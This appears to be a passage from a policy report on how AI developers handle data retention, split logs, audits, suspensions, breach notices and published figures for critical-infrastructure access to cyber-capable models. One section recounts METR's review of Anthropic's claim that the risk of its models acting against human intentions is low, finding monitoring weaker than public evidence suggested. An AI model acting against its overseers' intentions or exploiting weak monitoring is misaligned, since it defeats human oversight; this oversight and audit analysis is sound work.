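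Anthropic keeps data from use of its strongest models for 30 days by default. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the rule applies to business customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026), says that the rule covers whole sessions on all Mythos-class models and on future models of similar ability, and that it angered companies that handle sensitive data. Anthropic has since announced a softer arrangement, due in autumn 2026, under which companies with zero-retention policies would keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers. Until then, eligible companies can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any of their data.

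OpenAI went further towards deletion by promising eligible API customers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that it won't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Its older safety checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately, but a new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow signal about the type of activity. OpenAI began rolling out the system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

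Approval for Daybreak doesn't change a customer's retention settings, but anyone who wants GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must use the new system. Zero retention has never applied to personal ChatGPT plans, so a technician who joined Daybreak as an individual would have less privacy than a large company and shouldn't upload the town's drawings.

An alert is difficult to investigate without the text that triggered it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He adds that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. A town with two technicians probably can't take on that work, although a bank can.

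### Who should hold the logs

| Holder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Plant data stays with the plant | A dishonest user or an intruder can delete it, and small plants may not look after it |
| The AI developer | It can investigate quickly and compare accounts | One break-in could expose hundreds of plants |
| A third party | Neither of the others can quietly change it | Somebody has to pay for it, and it becomes a target too |

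None of these is enough alone, but the developer and the operator can split the log. The developer would keep the session record, without the drawings or full text, plus a hash of the complete session. The operator would keep the text. An auditor would pick sessions from the developer's list, ask the operator for the text, and recalculate the hashes. If a hash didn't match, someone would have changed the text. If the text were missing, the operator would have to explain why.

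The water works may have nowhere safe to keep its half. A sector body could store it encrypted, with the town holding one key and the state regulator a spare. The developer would still need an automatic check across sessions, much like OpenAI's, before it gave up the text. For the laboratory tier, a third party should hold the text on an isolated system, at least until the flaw is public and the vendor has released a patch.

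NERC's rules for the power grid offer a model for how long to keep each part. The standard that sets the 35-day patch cycle also requires operators to keep security logs from their most important systems for at least 90 days and evidence of compliance for three years. Keeping the text for 90 days and the thinner record for three years would suit the plant tier well.

### What grid audits and METR's reviews have shown

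In North America, regional bodies such as ReliabilityFirst audit grid operators against NERC's standards. The audits have legal force, and violations can lead to fines. Auditors ask for dated evidence that an operator did what the standard requires, so the grid operator in Alrich's account couldn't satisfy them with a plan that only explained a delay. But an operator can have complete documents and still have an unpatched plant. An audit of access tiers would have the same weakness if it checked only whether every session had a stated purpose.

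Outside audits of AI developers are much newer and have depended on the developers' consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's judgment of Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models acting against human intentions was low. The reviewers tended to agree, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

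The review is the best evidence that an auditor of monitoring has to see more than the public does, although it wasn't about customers' access. Someone who read only the public report would have come away with too good an impression.

METR has since gained much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate, and announces employee-like access for a METR team. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto and said it would require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

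Redaction still limited the next publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced. To avoid helping competitors, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and list what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

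Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges is right about authority, and more access doesn't solve that problem. A regulator could require audits of access tiers and choose the auditor, as happens on the power grid. Until one does, the contract could at least let the auditor disclose that the developer has ended the audit, and why.

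In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is about the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies' safety claims, because the companies don't make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Access tiers are easier to audit, because a developer can make plain claims such as "we phoned every plant on the number in the public register", and an auditor can phone some of the same plants to check.

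### Suspension

When a review finds something wrong, the developer has to decide how much access to cut off. OpenAI withdraws an individual's Daybreak approval if the person switches off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying key. That person keeps their ordinary account and its past conversations but has to apply again for Daybreak, and approval isn't guaranteed.

That is a sensible response to a security lapse, but the response to suspected misuse should depend on the case. If an account looks stolen, the developer should lock it immediately and phone the plant. If a technician has asked about equipment outside the agreed scope, the developer should first ask the manager, because the town may have bought a new PLC. The developer should suspend only that person's access, not the whole plant's, unless several accounts are involved, and a human reviewer should decide the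 case within a day or two. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer should restore access without requiring a new application.

A suspended plant should keep the open tier, since it may be dealing with an intruder. Suspension should also stop the automatic deletion of logs, or the evidence may disappear during the investigation.

### Telling the plants and vendors affected

The developer should tell the works which files a thief could have read. The town can't make its network diagram secret again, but it can change passwords and firewall rules and disconnect the maintenance link.

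If a thief got into a laboratory account that held an exploit, the vendor needs notice even if nobody has used the exploit yet, so that it can speed up the patch and publish a workaround early. The notice should name the product and the kind of flaw but leave out the exploit. Customers should hear from the vendor or CISA, because the AI developer doesn't know who they are.

An access programme could write the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act into its contracts. It should apply them to stolen accounts, confirmed misuse involving control equipment, and safeguard failures that gave users more than their tier allowed. Because CISA is short of staff, the first warning should fit on a page.

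### What to publish

Outsiders can't see the logs, so they need figures that show how the programme is working. Most of these figures can mislead if a developer publishes them alone.

| Figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, by tier | It may count only the users who complained |
| Typical and longest times to admission | They improve if reviewers stop checking carefully |
| Rejections and successful appeals, by type and size of applicant | Small groups give uncertain rates |
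| Share of staged misuse that the monitoring caught | The tests may have been easy |
| Suspensions, and how many the developer reversed | A low number may mean that nobody is looking |
| Flaws reported, patched and installed | The first is the easiest to count and helps plants least |

The sampling formula applies to small groups too. If 40 small utilities applied and the developer found no wrongful rejections among them, the true rate could still be as high as 3/40, or 7.5%. Readers can also sometimes identify a plant from figures for a small group, so the developer may have to combine figures from several states or delay publication.

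Installed patches are the hardest to count. Anthropic's figures for open-source software count patches but not installations, and a PLC vendor often doesn't know which of its customers have installed a patch. The yearly renewal of the plant tier would be a convenient time to collect this information, because technicians could report which patches they installed at the last outage.
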